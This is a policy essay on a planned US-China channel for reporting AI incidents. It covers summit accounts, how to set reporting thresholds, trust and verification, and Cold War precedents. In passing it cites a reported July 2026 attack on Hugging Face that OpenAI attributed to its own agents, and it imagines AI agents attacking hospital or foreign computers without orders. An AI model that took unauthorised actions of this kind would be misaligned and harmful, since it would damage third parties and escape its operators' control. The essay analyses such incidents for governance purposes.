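The White House's written summary left out most of what officials would need to run the US-China communication channel for AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the summary gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what information the two sides would share.

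In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. Those comparisons could matter more for the race than the incident channel, because common tests would give both governments similar evidence of how dangerous their systems are.

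Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times (2026), Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good, The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

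| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | What exists in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and an incident channel | Continued dialogue, an incident channel, joint prevention of misuse, AI under human control | Each government's own summary, with no operating rules for the channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Guardrails are good (Trump); humans must take part in military decisions (Bessent) | Closer communication on safety risks, AI under human control | General language on safety and human control, but nothing on military decisions |

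The promise is vague even in Bessent's account. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", and the second phrase would exclude many decisions. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only approve the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A rival can't tell from outside whether an officer studied a machine's recommendation carefully or approved it within seconds.

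A spoken understanding may still have some value if both presidents believe they made a promise. But Chinese officers who had read only their own government's account would not know about this one.

The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14–15 December. At the start of the month, Trump said that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). They would have to divide their attention between AI and tariffs, because a trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). It was unclear whether officials had held the separate exchange on AI that the White House had promised by November, and neither government was known to have used the incident channel.

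### What the incident channel still needs

AI gives rivals new ways to misread each other. War on the Rocks mentions a false AI-generated intelligence report that reportedly came close to starting a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. An AI system could also attack computers in another country without orders, and the victim would have to guess whether the attack was deliberate.

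A prompt notice from one government could help another tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Suppose an American AI agent disables a Chinese hospital's computers, and Beijing initially puts the chance that this was deliberate at 30 per cent. Suppose also that Washington would send a prompt, detailed notice after 90 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of deliberate attacks. Beijing's estimate should then fall to about 9 per cent if a notice arrives and rise to about 77 per cent if none does.

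The warning helps only because an attacker is less likely to send one. If attackers sent equally convincing notices 90 per cent of the time, Beijing's estimate would stay at 30 per cent. The two sides would therefore have to share details that are hard to fake, such as the agent's records, and those details might reveal how capable the system is or how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security thus applies to a hotline too. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, similarly said that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

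The 77 per cent figure suggests that having a channel carries a danger, because other governments may take silence as a sign of guilt when the silent government simply doesn't know what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company concluded only on 20 July 2026 that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11–13 July, and a week is a long delay in a crisis. Triolo therefore thinks each government first needs a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents. It would also need technical staff to run the channel.

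The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would give officials practice and reveal patterns early, but it would require them to disclose many embarrassing failures to a rival. Governments would accept a high threshold more easily, but the channel might go unused for years and fail when it was needed.

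Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. The incident channel suits accidents much better, because a government that has ordered an attack has little reason to report it honestly. She adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

### Opposition to slowing down

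Both governments have made clear that they intend to keep competing. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He added that it had "some bad elements" and that "we have to watch it". When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the United Nations Security Council a year earlier that the United States rejected centralised control of AI by international bodies.

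Chinese leaders have been less blunt about global rules and regularly call for international cooperation on AI. But China's latest five-year plan includes a call to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development", and the published Chinese accounts of the 2026 meetings contain no offer to slow down.

China's position on nuclear weapons suggests how it might respond to a proposed limit on AI. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* explains that China, which has more than 600 warheads, wants the United States and Russia, which have more than 5,000 each, to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit. A country that was behind in AI could similarly object that a freeze would make its rival's lead permanent. If so, an equal pause might be harder to negotiate than one that let the country behind catch up first, though the leader would be unlikely to welcome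 that.

Some supporters of cooperation accept that neither the United States nor China will slow down. In the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue that the United States doesn't need to trust China, share its best models or slow its own development to benefit from cooperating on safety. An AI cyberattack could spread through third countries and widely used software, so both powers would gain from containing it. This is a good argument for a channel to communicate about incidents. But Zhang and Du also describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma, and the cooperation they propose would not change the reward for racing.

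### United Nations and other multilateral work

The United Nations has imposed no limits on the leading AI powers. The General Assembly passed resolutions on AI in 2024, and in 2025 it set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. Its resolutions are recommendations, and neither the panel nor the dialogue can give orders to a state. The Security Council can make decisions that bind every member, but the United States and China can each veto them.

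Agreements outside the United Nations leave a similar gap. The Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it concerns human rights and democracy, allows exemptions for national security, and does not include China. The United States signed it but is not bound by its terms unless it ratifies it. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but it has no legal force. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). These may spread Chinese technology and standards, but they don't bind the United States.

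### A first step or a substitute

People who favour modest steps can point to the Cold War hotline, which eventually led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The superpowers agreed to set up the centers in 1987 and later used them to exchange the notifications their arms treaties required. An AI channel might develop in the same way. Trained staff in both capitals, an agreed list of dangerous events and laws requiring companies to report incidents would be useful to treaty inspectors as well as to the channel.

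Comparing safety tests might also change what governments believe about the danger. In the earlier example, where two governments disagreed about the risk, the optimistic one's plan to race made the cautious one race too. If shared test results raised the optimist's estimate above the 10 per cent threshold, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did. But if the tests made AI look safer than it was, sharing the results could encourage governments to race.

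During the Cold War, small measures may have accompanied larger ones without causing them, which weakens the evidence that one leads to the other. The superpowers signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within two months of agreeing on the hotline, too soon for the hotline to have built much trust. The missile crisis had frightened both governments, and that fear probably helped produce both agreements. In 1972, the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the SALT I limits on nuclear forces at the same summit.

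Friendly declarations also do not reliably lead to limits. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and two years later they signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles. Five nuclear powers repeated the sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the next month. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed it in Shenzhen. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that their declaration would not force anyone to comply.

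War on the Rocks warns that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself. Leaders can point to a dialogue as proof that they are dealing with the danger, which may reduce pressure to accept limits. A reliable channel could also make racing more attractive by reducing the chance that an accident leads to war, much as small safety improvements could increase the danger in Stafford and colleagues' model.

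Modest steps can replace limits, however, only if limits are achievable. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. China is behind the United States but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to keep racing. If he is right, abandoning the talks would not have produced a treaty. The objection would be stronger if political support for limits grew. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has already called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. If an administration answered such demands by citing its dialogue with China, the talks would be helping to prevent limits.

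How the governments use the channel could help settle this disagreement. If one side promptly reported an embarrassing accident, that would suggest the two were building trust. So would new reporting laws in both countries, or an agreement to discuss the size of planned training runs, because these would be useful only if the governments took the exchange seriously. Several years of meetings without an agreed list of incidents would suggest the opposite, as would a serious accident that neither side reported. A crisis over Taiwan would be a harder test, because each government would be tempted to suspend the talks to punish the other. The Shenzhen meeting did go ahead three days after Washington tightened its chip controls, but both presidents also had a trade truce to protect.
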